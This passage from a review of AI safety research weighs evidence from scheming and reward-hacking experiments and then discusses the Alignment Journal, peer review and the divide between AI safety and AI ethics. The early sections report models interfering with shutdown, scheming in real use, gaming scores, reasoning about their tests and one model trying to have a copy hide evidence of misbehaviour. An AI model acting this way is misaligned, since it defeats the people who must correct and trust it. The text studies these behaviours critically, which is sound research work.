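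The complaint about language is the most doubtful of the four. Deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something the deceiver does not believe, so deception is hard to define without mentioning beliefs. The comparison with the actor can also support the opposite conclusion, because people who use a chatbot deal with the character it is playing and have good reason to care how that character behaves. Researchers can describe the character's aims without claiming that anything underneath the character shares them, as long as they test whether the description predicts what the model does next.

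### Experiments with better controls

Later work has taken up much of the criticism. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) accept that human-like terms can be useful but want the evidence to match the claim. A paper needs less evidence to say what a model did than to say what inside the model caused it. They describe the research as arguably still pre-paradigmatic, in Kuhn's sense.

Researchers also reran parts of earlier experiments. Some studies report that a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave more generally, and they usually have another AI model judge its answers. Gupta and colleagues scored one set of answers with different judges and scoring methods, and the rate of misbehaviour ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They then trained a model on harmless but odd material, including unpopular tastes in art, and their judge still classed 5.88% of its coherent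 answers as misaligned. A reported rate of 6% is therefore weak evidence of general misbehaviour unless the study also gives the rate for a model trained on harmless but odd material.

Gupta and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which models interfered with attempts to shut them down. Other researchers found that much of this behaviour came from unclear instructions and an incentive to finish the task. Gupta and colleagues present both as simpler explanations than self-preservation. Unclear instructions are a simpler explanation, but the incentive to finish the task is close to Omohundro's original argument, in which a machine protects itself only because it has something to finish. Researchers could test Omohundro's idea by making the instructions completely clear and checking whether the interference continued.

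*SchemeArena* (2026) varies such factors separately. Its experiments test when AI agents scheme without guidance, what helps them succeed when guided, and whether reasoning about a scheme leads to action. Another AI model simulates the agents' tools, which makes the comparisons consistent but the setting less realistic.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for evidence from real use by searching for conversations with AI systems that people had posted on X. From more than 183,000 transcripts, they identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, none of them catastrophic. Monthly incidents rose 4.9 times over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7 times, so growing interest in the subject probably does not explain the whole increase, though growing use of AI agents might. The total also includes behaviour that the researchers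 call only "scheming-related", such as openly disobeying an instruction. The figures cannot be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many uneventful conversations went unposted, but they show that some of this behaviour occurs outside experiments.

### What a demonstration can show about future systems

Researchers can learn most about future systems from a demonstration when they know what caused the behaviour and can say whether the cause will still be present. They come fairly close to this with reward hacking, which requires a score that differs from the real task and a process that searches for high scores. These conditions led to a radio instead of a clock, agents that failed in gridworlds, and stolen answers in METR's tests, although the systems had little else in common. Better systems will search more thoroughly, and nobody knows how to write a perfect score for most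 tasks, so we should expect the problem to persist. Developers may make it rarer by repairing tests and changing how they train models. None of these experiments shows whether reward hacking could ever lead to a catastrophe.

Scheming is harder to extrapolate because researchers still disagree about what causes it in present systems, and the same laboratory result can fit two explanations. Scheming may come mainly from confusing instructions, in which case clearer ones may stop it. Or training may have given the model a lasting aim of its own, which a more capable model may pursue more effectively.

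A test result that shows no problem is also hard to interpret. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model has some dangerous tendency, and has a test that never raises a false alarm. If the test catches the tendency 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 9%. If it catches the tendency only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 44%. Researchers can estimate the catch rate by training a model to misbehave and checking whether the test detects it, but a model that learned on its own to hide its misbehaviour might be harder to catch.

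In 2016 Amodei and colleagues suggested leaving deliberate loopholes as trip wires to catch agents that exploit them, but warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise them. Ten years later METR found GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported such faults. It would worry more if a later model showed far fewer, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. This worry is reasonable, but it could become impossible to disprove if researchers treated both visible faults and their absence as signs of danger. To tell whether a model is safer or just hides its faults better, evaluators need evidence beyond its behaviour in a test. METR says this would take deep access to a company's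 internal systems, which evaluators do not get in traditional pre-release tests.

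## Journals, conferences and peer review in AI safety

AI safety researchers managed largely without a journal of their own until 2026. METR can publish a report on its own website and expect people who follow AI to read it, but a little-known mathematician with a forty-page proof about how AI agents learn has no such audience. She needs someone to check the proof and, later, a hiring committee to believe that it was checked. In most fields, a journal meets both needs.

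### What a journal does for a new field

Peer review gives readers who cannot follow a paper's argument some reason to trust it, because two or three competent people have read it closely and recommended it. Many of the foundations and governments that fund alignment research are such readers. Passing peer review also helps the author's career, because a committee of mathematicians may never have heard of the online forum where her post was highly rated.

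Journals also preserve one fixed version of a paper that everyone can find, whereas a forum post can change after other people have cited it. Finally, editors do boundary work when they accept or reject papers, because their decisions set the field's scope and show newcomers what counts as a contribution.

### The Alignment Forum's case against a journal

The founders of the Alignment Forum, a website for technical alignment research, thought they could do most of this better online. According to the EA Forum, the site opened on 29 October 2018 and replaced a smaller forum from about 2015. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) wrote that he and his colleagues, who also ran LessWrong, particularly wanted to make it easier for new people to start doing research.

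The AI Alignment Forum's founding statement says that two decades earlier its creators might have put their effort into a conference or a journal. They now thought a forum could provide "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review" and so help the field develop good standards and methods.

Only 50 to 100 members could post directly to the AI Alignment Forum. The site copied everything they wrote there to LessWrong, where anyone could reply. Members could also promote other people's good posts from LessWrong to the Forum. By the time the team published the site's *Welcome & FAQ!*, shortly before the Forum's third birthday, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. From August 2021, non-members could also submit work directly. The team promised them a decision within three days and at least one sentence of explanation if it rejected the work.

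The Forum had something like editors, who were strict about membership. It usually went to people whose work had already excited several members, and a professional job in alignment was not enough. The team also hoped the site would become the field's archive and library. The Forum set a scope, kept a record and filtered for quality, but it did so for people who already trusted its members' judgement.

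This was a sensible plan for 2018. The founders estimated that 50 to 100 people worked in the field, no more than the number of authors Price expected in a single specialty. A journal that needed three referees for every paper would soon have had to ask authors' friends to review their work. The Forum also suited what researchers wanted to read. In a survey of 34 people invited to try it, new theoretical research scored 4.4 out of 5, and informal discussion of methods and background assumptions, which few journals would have printed, scored 4.1.

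Researchers used the Forum heavily. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), a systematic analysis of the literature, collected 2,138 pieces from the Forum and 707 full-length papers from arXiv, the server where most machine-learning researchers post preprints. It also found that the main form of communication varied by subfield, so no single venue was likely to suit them all.

The founders' claim that review would be more comprehensive was the weak part of their case. Votes and comments amount to peer review only if someone who understands the work reads it carefully, and nobody on a forum has a duty to read any particular post. The Alignment Journal's organisers say that online, only the most popular work can count on close attention from experts. They were promoting an alternative, but their explanation is convincing. A long proof with an unexciting conclusion is the kind of work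 forum readers skip.

### Speed, depth and career value

Forums, preprints, workshops, conferences and established journals each do some of the work of publishing and reviewing AI safety research. The table relies mainly on the Alignment Journal organisers' account of these alternatives to their journal, so it probably describes them somewhat less favourably than their supporters would.

| Venue | Speed | Depth of review | Value to an academic career |
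|---|---|---|---|
| Online forum | Immediate | Very uneven; popular posts may get many expert comments and others none | Low outside the field |
| Preprint | Usually a few days | No formal review | Modest, because the author still has to publish the work elsewhere |
| Workshop | Faster than a full conference, but tied to an event | Usually light | Low, because a workshop paper is not a formal publication |
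| Machine-learning conference | About three months after a deadline | Several referees, often rushed | High in computer science |
| Established journal | Often slow | Can be thorough, but referees may not know the alignment literature | High in the journal's own discipline |

The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had a track for alignment papers. Submissions were due on 1 August 2025. The organisers sent the first rejections on 12 September and planned to announce final decisions on 8 November, 99 days after the deadline. That is quick by academic standards, but anyone who missed the deadline had to try another venue or wait for the next year's. The track is also evidence against the Alignment Journal organisers' claim that alignment does not yet have a good home at conferences.

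Theorists have more reason to worry about how thoroughly referees read. The *Submission instructions* for Algorithmic Learning Theory, a conference on the mathematics of machine learning, set no page limit but warn that referees may not read past page 12. If a forty-page proof has a mistake on page 30, the paper may be accepted without any referee having read that page.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards, had similar complaints about conferences. In October 2026 the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) began to accept papers throughout the year instead of by one annual deadline. Its editors explained that a conference that assigns all its referees at once has to choose them partly for their availability rather than their expertise. It also has to announce all its decisions on the same day, even if one paper needs more discussion. The editors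 kept their own conference, however, and will expect authors to present their papers there if they are accepted in time.

A researcher might use several of these venues for the same work, posting an idea on a forum, improving it with readers' comments, putting a preprint online and then submitting it to a conference. Because the forum and the preprint server have already made the work available, a later journal needs to provide the careful reading that the earlier stages may not have supplied, rather than fast distribution.

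### The Alignment Journal

Early in 2026, Jess Riedel, of NTT Research, and Dan MacKinlay, a former scientist at Australia's national research agency, announced plans for the Alignment Journal. In the first announcement, they and their colleagues argued that peer review is a public good that nobody has enough reason to supply, since referees do hours of work that few people see. The organisers proposed to pay referees, publish part of what they wrote and use AI for some of the routine work.

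Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe of University College London, Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind, and Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist formerly associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Seven advisers, including Paul Christiano and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, offer guidance but do not normally handle papers. An adviser can agree to serve as ombudsman for complaints against the editors.

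The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the Alignment Journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the field's largest donors, added money, and Riedel's employer provided in-kind support. The nonprofit Principles of Intelligence manages the funds until the journal can become independent.

#### What the editors will and won't consider

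The editors want work on the scientific foundations of understanding, predicting and steering AI systems. They ask whether a paper's main claim would still matter without the particular model, dataset or benchmark it used. A theorem easily meets this standard, and a conceptual argument might too if it is "precise enough to be wrong". They also ask for negative results, such as counterexamples to a claimed guarantee or an attempt at a formal theory that failed for a reason the author can explain.

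An accepted paper has to be correct and improve our understanding of intelligent systems. It should also be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read at that moment, which is a demanding standard. The editors will reject some kinds of paper without sending them to referees:

- benchmarks and datasets
- tests of what a model can do or tends to do, if they include no theoretical or conceptual advance
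- reports of what researchers found inside a model, without a formal claim about what such findings can establish
- training techniques that lack a principled basis and that authors judge mainly by performance
- attacks and defences that do not engage with theory
- surveys without deep synthesis, and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution

These rules exclude much of the experimental work that made AI safety more respectable. The editors would probably reject METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, because it covers one model's performance on one set of tasks. Yet the editors also say they welcome rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in advanced systems. Authors will not know how much theory such a study needs until the editors have accepted or rejected some.

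#### Reviewer abstracts

Most journals don't publish referees' reports, so readers learn only that the editors accepted the paper. The organisers of the Alignment Journal wanted to preserve more of the referees' work, so one referee writes a "reviewer abstract" (now called a "review summary"), which appears beside the authors' own abstract. It describes the paper's contribution, its weaknesses and who would benefit from reading it.

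Referees remain anonymous during the discussion. Under the plans published in April, the editors normally name the referees of accepted papers, and a referee can sign the abstract. Authors need not agree with everything in the abstract, but they can withdraw the paper if they find the abstract unacceptable and cannot persuade the referee or editor to change it. This gives authors some power to soften criticism, because a referee who has spent weeks on a paper may drop a harsh sentence rather than see the paper withdrawn.

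#### What a referee would earn

In *An Alignment Journal* (7 April 2026), Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues proposed a starting schedule of payments for referees. A referee would get $100 plus $20 per page, excluding appendices, which comes to $500 for a 20-page paper. The editors would double this base payment for an excellent review, add $100 for every week the review arrived before a four-week deadline, and pay $300 for the reviewer abstract.

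| Part of the payment | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| $100 plus $20 × 20 pages | $500 | $500 |
| Doubling for excellence | $0 | $500 |
| Bonus for speed | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | $0 | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

The doubling applies only to the basic payment, not to the bonus for speed. On a 20-page paper, an excellent review earns an extra $500 and each week saved earns $100, so a referee who wants the money should take the time to do the job well. But on a paper shorter than ten pages, a standard review that arrives three weeks early earns more than an excellent one that arrives on the deadline. The organisers expected to adjust the figures, and they might need to do so for short papers.

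They considered an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable for careful review. They estimated that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, including salaries, so the review would add 1.5% to 6%. That seems cheap if it catches serious errors, but authors pay nothing, so the money has to come from someone else.

#### The trial at ODYSSEY

The organisers had already tried paid review and reviewer abstracts on papers from ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference on the mathematics of alignment in the ILIAD series. They offered $200 for a useful review, another $200 if it was excellent, and $100 for the abstract. Papers averaged two and a half reviews at about $300 each, so the total was roughly $850 a paper, including the abstract.

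The organisers had feared arguments between authors and referees over the abstracts, but there were very few. The three examples they published are candid. One anonymous referee described a paper by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, who is one of the Alignment Journal's advisers, as a fairly straightforward though useful extension of known results. Another referee, Daniel Herrmann, warned readers that Abram Demski's theorems about decision theory relied on strong assumptions and that the proofs might seem anticlimactic. Although the organisers chose these examples, they show that a referee can publish real criticism under this system.

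The trial provides much less evidence about payment. First reports arrived promptly, but referees were slow to reply after the conference. The organisers may need to pay for the whole conversation instead of just the first report, or people may simply work faster before a conference than after it. The trial had no comparison group of unpaid referees reviewing similar papers. When the organisers described the trial, they had not yet paid the referees or asked them what they thought of the payments.

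#### AI in the review process

The Alignment Journal's organisers plan to let authors and referees use AI freely, provided that they take responsibility for what they write and that referees disclose their use. In their plans, the most urgent use of AI is finding referees. In a survey of journal editors, 75% said the hardest part of their work was finding referees and getting them to accept. Large publishers search databases of past referees, which a young field does not have. A language model can suggest, for example, an economist whose work on contracts bears on a paper about AI agents, and an editor loses little by ignoring a bad suggestion.

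AI can also write reviews. For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave each of 22,977 submissions one labelled AI review, without a score or a recommendation. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated these reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, by an especially large margin for finding technical errors. But the AI was weak at judging whether work was new or important, and only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation. The Alignment Journal's editors ask about insight and value as well as correctness, so AI will probably help them most with checking correctness, which is the easiest part of the decision.

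Paying referees makes it riskier to let them use AI freely. A specialised AI report costs about $30, and a referee could lightly rewrite one and collect several hundred dollars plus a bonus for speed. The organisers intend to show referees such a report only after they have submitted their own, and they rely on reputation to discourage laziness. An editor who knows the subject might well notice a report copied from AI, but a journal that uses referees from many disciplines will often have editors who don't know the referee's field.

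#### Opening in October

The organisers of *The Alignment Journal* first invited selected authors to submit papers and said they would open submissions to everyone in October 2026. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal that anyone could now submit.

After the Alignment Journal opened for submissions, its website listed four papers under review and invited readers to nominate themselves as referees. One paper proposes a rule that lets a panel of AI reviewers safely approve another AI's actions, even if none of the reviewers can be assumed trustworthy. Another examines when a slightly wrong version of human values would lead to catastrophe. Three of the nine referee places on these papers were filled. That sample is too small to show whether payment attracts enough referees, but the share of places filled is worth tracking.

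### A field that reviews its own work

Critics could complain that alignment researchers have set up a journal to approve one another's papers. If every referee already believes that superintelligent machines are coming, a paper can assume this without being challenged. The requirement that a paper be valuable to alignment researchers strengthens the worry, because a sceptical outsider can check a proof but is not one of the readers who must find the paper valuable.

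Every specialist journal has this problem to some extent, since only cryobiologists can referee most papers on cryobiology. The organisers have also done more than many editors to limit it. They want referees from neighbouring disciplines, and editors will typically invite no more than one of an author's suggested referees. Several of the senior editors have reputations in statistics, neuroscience or engineering that they would not want to damage by publishing weak papers. Letting referees nominate themselves could bring in knowledgeable strangers or authors' friends, so much depends on how carefully editors check the nominees.

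Few people outside the transhumanist movement valued its journal. The Alignment Journal will avoid this only if people outside alignment come to respect it, for instance if a mathematics department counts one of its papers towards a promotion. Nobody can know yet whether they will, and the editors cannot win that respect by declaring high standards.

### Donors who pay the referees

Another complaint is about money. The organisers admit that donors will naturally influence how the journal develops, and that outsiders may see paid review as another way for researchers to pocket charitable funds. Referees are paid the same whether they recommend acceptance or rejection, so the payments give them no direct reason to please the donors. Donors have more influence over who runs the journal and whether it continues. An editor who depends on them might hesitate to accept a paper that undermines research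 they support, even if nobody mentions the subject.

Payment could also make referees less willing to help. The organisers mention Israeli day-care centres where more parents collected their children late after the centres began to fine them, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could buy. Similarly, a researcher who would have reviewed a paper out of duty might decide that $600 is not worth a weekend. Some of the best referees cannot take the money, because most staff of the UK AI Security Institute and many foreign students are not allowed to. The organisers will offer to send their fees to a charity, but concede that this is a much weaker incentive.

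The organisers say they will change or abandon the payments if they do harm. To find out whether they do, the organisers would have to compare paid and unpaid reviews of similar papers, which the ODYSSEY trial did not do.

### Ethics and governance left out

The editors say they are unlikely at present to review papers on the ethics, governance or social effects of AI, or on how people interact with it. They do accept moral philosophy, including work on the nature of moral truth. They could therefore consider a paper on how to combine many people's values in one machine, but probably not one on who should have the legal power to choose those values.

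The organisers have practical reasons for starting narrowly. They think machine-learning conferences serve foundational theory particularly badly, and editors should not judge papers they don't understand. They also leave the board free to widen the scope later. But if the field's most visible journal publishes only theory, a student may conclude that theory is the serious part of alignment and governance is optional, even if the organisers don't intend this.

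The excluded work has other outlets, such as The Unjournal, which arranges public evaluations of research. Its *Team Discussion* (2026) considers a faster and lighter track for AI governance papers, and whether the organisation could cover more technical safety research without duplicating the Alignment Journal.

The first volume of the journal *Philosophy of AI* opens with an article on existential risk from AI and replies to it. Philosophers have long used this format, and it suits speculative claims well. No referee can certify whether advanced AI will destroy humanity, but critics can show readers exactly where they think an argument fails. A reviewer abstract gives a critic only a few hundred words and is mainly meant to help readers decide whether to read the paper. For a proof, however, published replies are a poor substitute for having someone check every line.

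*Philosophy of AI* also presents the founding argument of AI safety to an established discipline, much as the bioethics journals did for human enhancement. The Alignment Journal's organisers have a harder task, because they want mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers to accept the same journal's peer review as a mark of quality. Those disciplines disagree about what makes a good paper, and the organisers acknowledge that alignment has few settled methods of its own.

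### Arriving late

A sceptic might also say that the journal has come too late. Some researchers avoid universities because they think AI changes too fast and long careers may not matter, and the same reasons count against slow peer review.

The narrow scope partly addresses this, since a theorem about learning agents remains valid when a company releases a new model. Authors must also post a preprint, so others can use the result before the referees finish. The organisers hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, though they do not expect to manage that at first. Even if review stays slow, it is still worth having for work that people will be using years later.

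The timing is good in one respect. Alignment researchers already had many results and arguments that no existing venue reviewed well, whereas the founders of *NanoEthics* had a journal before they had a distinct subject. There were hardly enough people to review this work in 2018, but there may be enough now.

The organisers warn that the journal could fail, waste researchers' time or become a bottleneck for people chasing status. They have promised to publish figures on review times, referees' workload and authors' satisfaction. Those figures will show whether the journal is efficient, but a better test of its reviewing would be to count the serious errors that referees catch in papers forum readers had already praised.

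## The division between AI safety and AI ethics

The Alignment Journal's editors expect to reject most papers on the ethics and governance of AI. Many people who write such papers work in AI ethics, which has historically studied present harms, such as biased decisions, lost privacy and systems nobody is accountable for. AI ethics and AI safety both aim to stop AI from hurting people, so an outsider could easily mistake them for a single field. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made that mistake until 2022, when he took leave to work on safety at OpenAI and learned, he said, that the two communities "despise each other". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) says he thinks this overstates the hostility, but not by as much as one might hope.

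### How researchers draw a boundary

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term boundary work for arguments over what and who belongs in a field. Few groups do it as openly as the Society for Cryobiology did with its bylaw. Most boundary work happens in the course of other decisions. Writing a definition, planning a conference, picking referees or advertising a job leaves some people's work outside the field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, mention several such disputes among AI researchers, over who is doing "real" safety or "serious" ethics, which venues give a paper status, and which problems deserve money or a government's attention.

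Researchers can also define a field broadly enough to include another. Juric, Sandic and Brcic's *AI safety* (2020), which counted publications up to 2019, divided AI safety into technical safety, AI ethics and AI policy. It listed fairness as a topic in technical safety, but later studies have put fairness research in AI ethics.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that a field's boundaries influence what its members read, whom they work with, how they judge one another, and which of them officials consult as experts. The boundary between AI safety and AI ethics also appears in the safety frameworks of leading AI developers, which specify the dangers that require the companies to act. According to Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most, with the exception of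 Nvidia's and Cohere's, set no threshold for racial discrimination. Under most of the others, a company could follow its framework exactly and still release a model that discriminates.

### What each side says about the other

Critics in AI ethics say that talk of extinction takes money, talent and public attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. They point to documented harms. In 2019, for example, researchers showed that an algorithm used in American health care referred too few Black patients for extra help. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the worry as "deferred justice", in which fair treatment has to wait until somebody has dealt with a speculative disaster. The wait could be endless, because nobody can prove that the disaster will not happen.

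People in AI safety reply that present harms are not the only ones that matter. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that bias and discrimination need urgent attention but that machines more intelligent than us are a more serious threat. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that once we are all extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". That is true, but it applies only if extinction happens, so it does not help a government divide a budget when the risk is, say, 1%. Häggström argues, more convincingly, that anyone who wants safety researchers to be quiet needs to show that the risk is negligible, and he finds that critics rarely try. He also objects to calling the risk "long-term", because many experts think the decisive advances could come within ten years.

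Engineers have a separate complaint about AI ethics, which Roytburg and Miller call the Scoping Argument. A demand for justice or inclusion may be right, but it doesn't specify what a programmer should change in a model. This is a fair criticism of some recommendations but a weak reason to ignore a problem, since nobody knows how to express a safety requirement such as "do not deceive us" in code either.

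Häggström expected to find each side telling the other to stop, but such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He says his own sympathies are mainly with safety. A possible explanation, less flattering to safety researchers, is that people whose field is gaining money and publicity have little reason to complain about a rival's share.

### Whether safety's gain is ethics' loss

The complaint that AI safety distracts from AI ethics assumes that the total amount of public attention is fixed. Suppose the public gives 100 units of attention to the social effects of AI, 20 to safety and 80 to ethics. If safety rises to 60 and the total stays the same, ethics falls to 40. But alarming news about safety may also make people more interested in AI's effects generally. If the total grows to 150 and safety still gets 60, ethics rises to 90, even though its share has fallen.

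Häggström cites two early attempts to find out whether attention to AI safety helps or harms AI ethics. Grunewald looked at several measures of attention and funding for AI ethics after two open letters about extinction made headlines in spring 2023, and found that AI ethics gained substantially during the rest of that year. This does not show that the letters helped, because GPT-4 came out at about the same time and made people curious about everything to do with AI. In an experiment, which deals with that problem better, Friedrich found that people who had first read about safety concerns showed more support for tackling the problems that AI ethics studies. But people can express support for one cause without giving up another, whereas a foundation that funds one project may have to refuse another.

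Silva collected 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three natural language processing, and three AI ethics. A language model classified each paper by its main focus, based on the title and abstract. A second model then examined the safety and ethics papers more closely and removed those in which the subject was secondary. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

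| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 | 38 times |
| Safety papers as a share of all papers | 0.5% | 6.4% | 13 times |
| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 | 3.8 times |
| Ethics papers as a share of all papers | 4.6% | 6.0% | 1.3 times |

The number of safety papers grew 38-fold, but their share of all papers grew only 13-fold because the conferences nearly tripled in size. If safety had kept its 2020 share, it would have had about 99 papers in 2025, and the rest of the increase came from its larger share. Growth was fastest between 2023 and 2024, when the number of safety papers rose from 160 to 580.

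Ethics stayed at roughly 5–7% of accepted papers throughout, and the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, so safety did not push ethics out of these conferences. That counts against the simplest version of the distraction argument. But safety had overtaken ethics by 2025, by a wider margin at the machine-learning and language conferences (6.4% to 4.2%), and we cannot know how much ethics would have grown if safety had not. Conferences can also accept more papers every year, whereas ministers' time and front-page news space are limited, so safety could still displace ethics in politics and the press.

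### What safety papers leave out

Silva's main concern is anti-Black racism. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race in the title or abstract, and 6 of those mention it only as an attribute in a dataset. None names Black communities. Across both fields, race is a substantial topic in 254 papers. The three ethics conferences published 139 of these (55%), but only 2.5% of all papers in the collection. The number of race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, while their share of ethics research stayed at 5–7%.

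Silva explains the pattern using the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats the well-off white man as if he stood for all humanity. On this account, people call a harm a catastrophe if it would affect such men, and bias if it falls on Black people.

Part of the finding follows from the definitions, as Silva acknowledges. Silva instructed the language model to classify most work on social bias in language models as ethics, so papers about race were unlikely to be classified as safety. The conferences where the papers appeared are better evidence, since Silva's definitions had no influence on which papers they accepted. The most persuasive evidence is a handful of papers in which researchers found that filters and classifiers for abusive language harm people who write in African American English. Such a filter is a safety measure, and one that mistreats ordinary users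 is faulty, yet the researchers published their results as ethics.

The figures don't show why the boundary lies where it does. Wynter's theory would predict this pattern, but we would also expect it if people who study discrimination simply sent their papers to conferences whose referees know the subject.

Safety papers also say little about people in general. Only 11% mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Few are about catastrophes either. Silva found only 28 papers, or 1.3%, on controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. That count understates the interest in catastrophe, because someone who works on training may worry about extinction without saying so in an abstract, and because Silva left out forums, preprints and company reports. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers at these conferences are about how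 models work inside, how to make them misbehave, and how to train them to behave better.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied whether people in the two fields work together. They searched 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard false matches, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labelled each paper as safety, ethics or mixed according to the keywords it matched, and each author according to their papers. They then linked authors who had written together in a network, leaving out the 78% who had only one paper.

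Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Here it means the proportion of ties that join two authors from the same camp, which was 83.1%. The rate was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. It may seem odd that the overall rate is higher than both, but the figures are consistent. Suppose there are 100 ties between the camps, 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

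- Safety researchers have 377 ties, of which 277 (73.5%) are with one another.
- Ethics researchers have 314 ties, of which 214 (68.2%) are with one another.
- The whole network has 591 ties, of which 491 (83.1%) are within a camp.

Each tie between the camps lowers both camps' rates but counts only once in the rate for the whole network. If two camps of equal size chose co-authors at random, about half of all ties would be within a camp, so 83.1% is high.

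The method accounts for some of that figure, however. Authors get their labels from their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so they tend to have the same label even if neither cares which camp the other belongs to. In addition, 51% of the authors in the network matched keywords from both sides, and these are the people most likely to connect the two fields. The three rates fit a calculation with only two camps, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left these people out or assigned each of them to a side.

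The study also does not compare AI safety and AI ethics with other pairs of fields. Specialists in computer vision and in translation probably also write mostly with others in their own specialty, without any hostility between the two groups. Co-authorship is also only one kind of contact. An ethics researcher may read safety papers every week, borrow their methods and argue with safety researchers at conferences without ever writing a paper with one. Roytburg and Miller accept that they measured social and institutional separation, not a complete lack of shared ideas.

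They also warn that the connection between the fields depends on a few people. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and the best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of these chains. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of this dependence therefore comes from the structure of the whole network, in which a few prolific authors link most of the others, and has little to do with the division between safety and ethics.

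Another test gives better evidence of a gap. Chains of at most five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. The difference is real but moderate, and smaller than the 83.1% suggests.

### Shared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, both at Carnegie Mellon University, looked for problems that the two fields share. For ethics, they used all 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. Safety had no comparable conference, so they combined 383 papers from their earlier review with 1,397 from laboratories and individual researchers. One of them then read the titles and abstracts of all 3,550 papers and assigned up to three risks and three remedies to each.

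Some subjects belonged almost entirely to one field. Only ethics researchers regularly asked the people a system would affect to help design it, and only safety researchers monitored a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. But both fields studied unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use, and how to learn what people value. Both also wanted to explain what AI systems do. An ethics researcher might want an explanation that helps someone challenge an automated decision, while a safety researcher wants to understand the system well enough to stop it from failing. Both fields use autoencoders, which are networks trained to encode data in a new form and then reconstruct it. Ethics researchers use them to understand bias in what a model has learned, and safety researchers use them to find concepts that people can interpret.

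The two sets of abstracts have grown more similar in wording over the years, with safety moving towards ethics more than the reverse. This may mean the fields are converging, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that researchers who write with the same AI tools would also start to sound alike. Their sample of ethics papers is not fully representative, because it leaves out machine-learning and language conferences, where about two-thirds of ethics papers appear by Silva's count.

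They describe four ways of handling the tension:

- **Radical confrontation:** people try to discredit the other side.
- **Disengagement:** they refuse to discuss the disagreement and say they just want to get on with technical work.
- **Compartmentalized coexistence:** they share a conference or a committee but keep to separate agendas, so one group handles fairness and the other handles alignment.
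- **Critical bridging:** they state openly what they disagree about and work together on problems that both sides have.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging, which starts with shared problems and leaves aside philosophical differences. They argue that if the two fields merely coexist, problems that need both kinds of knowledge go unstudied, and each field reinvents what the other already knows. The filters that mistreat speakers of African American English are a good example of a problem that needs both.

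They did not count how often researchers behave in each of these ways or compare the results. Their evidence shows shared problems to work on, but does not show that working on them would reduce the hostility. They also concede that confrontation can be useful because it exposes hidden assumptions, and that a compromise may let a company look responsible without changing anything.

### What should count as AI safety

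Researchers agree much more about what counts as AI ethics than about what counts as AI safety. Silva examined papers that Roytburg and Miller had also classified. Of the papers they called ethics, 81% also met Silva's definition of ethics, but only 27% of those they called safety met Silva's definition of safety. Most of the other papers they called safety were about reliability or ordinary machine learning. Any figure for the size of AI safety should therefore come with the definition used.

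Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to settle what counts as AI safety with a very broad definition, the Safety Conception. Under this definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Research on bias, privacy and misinformation all qualifies. Some AI research is still excluded because it does not aim to reduce harm, such as work on how AI could improve political representation or on who may legitimately hold power over others.

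Many safety researchers would accept this definition, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that they do not follow it in practice. Some treat the field as being about catastrophes from future systems. Others treat it as a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude philosophical arguments such as Bostrom's and many proposals for regulation.

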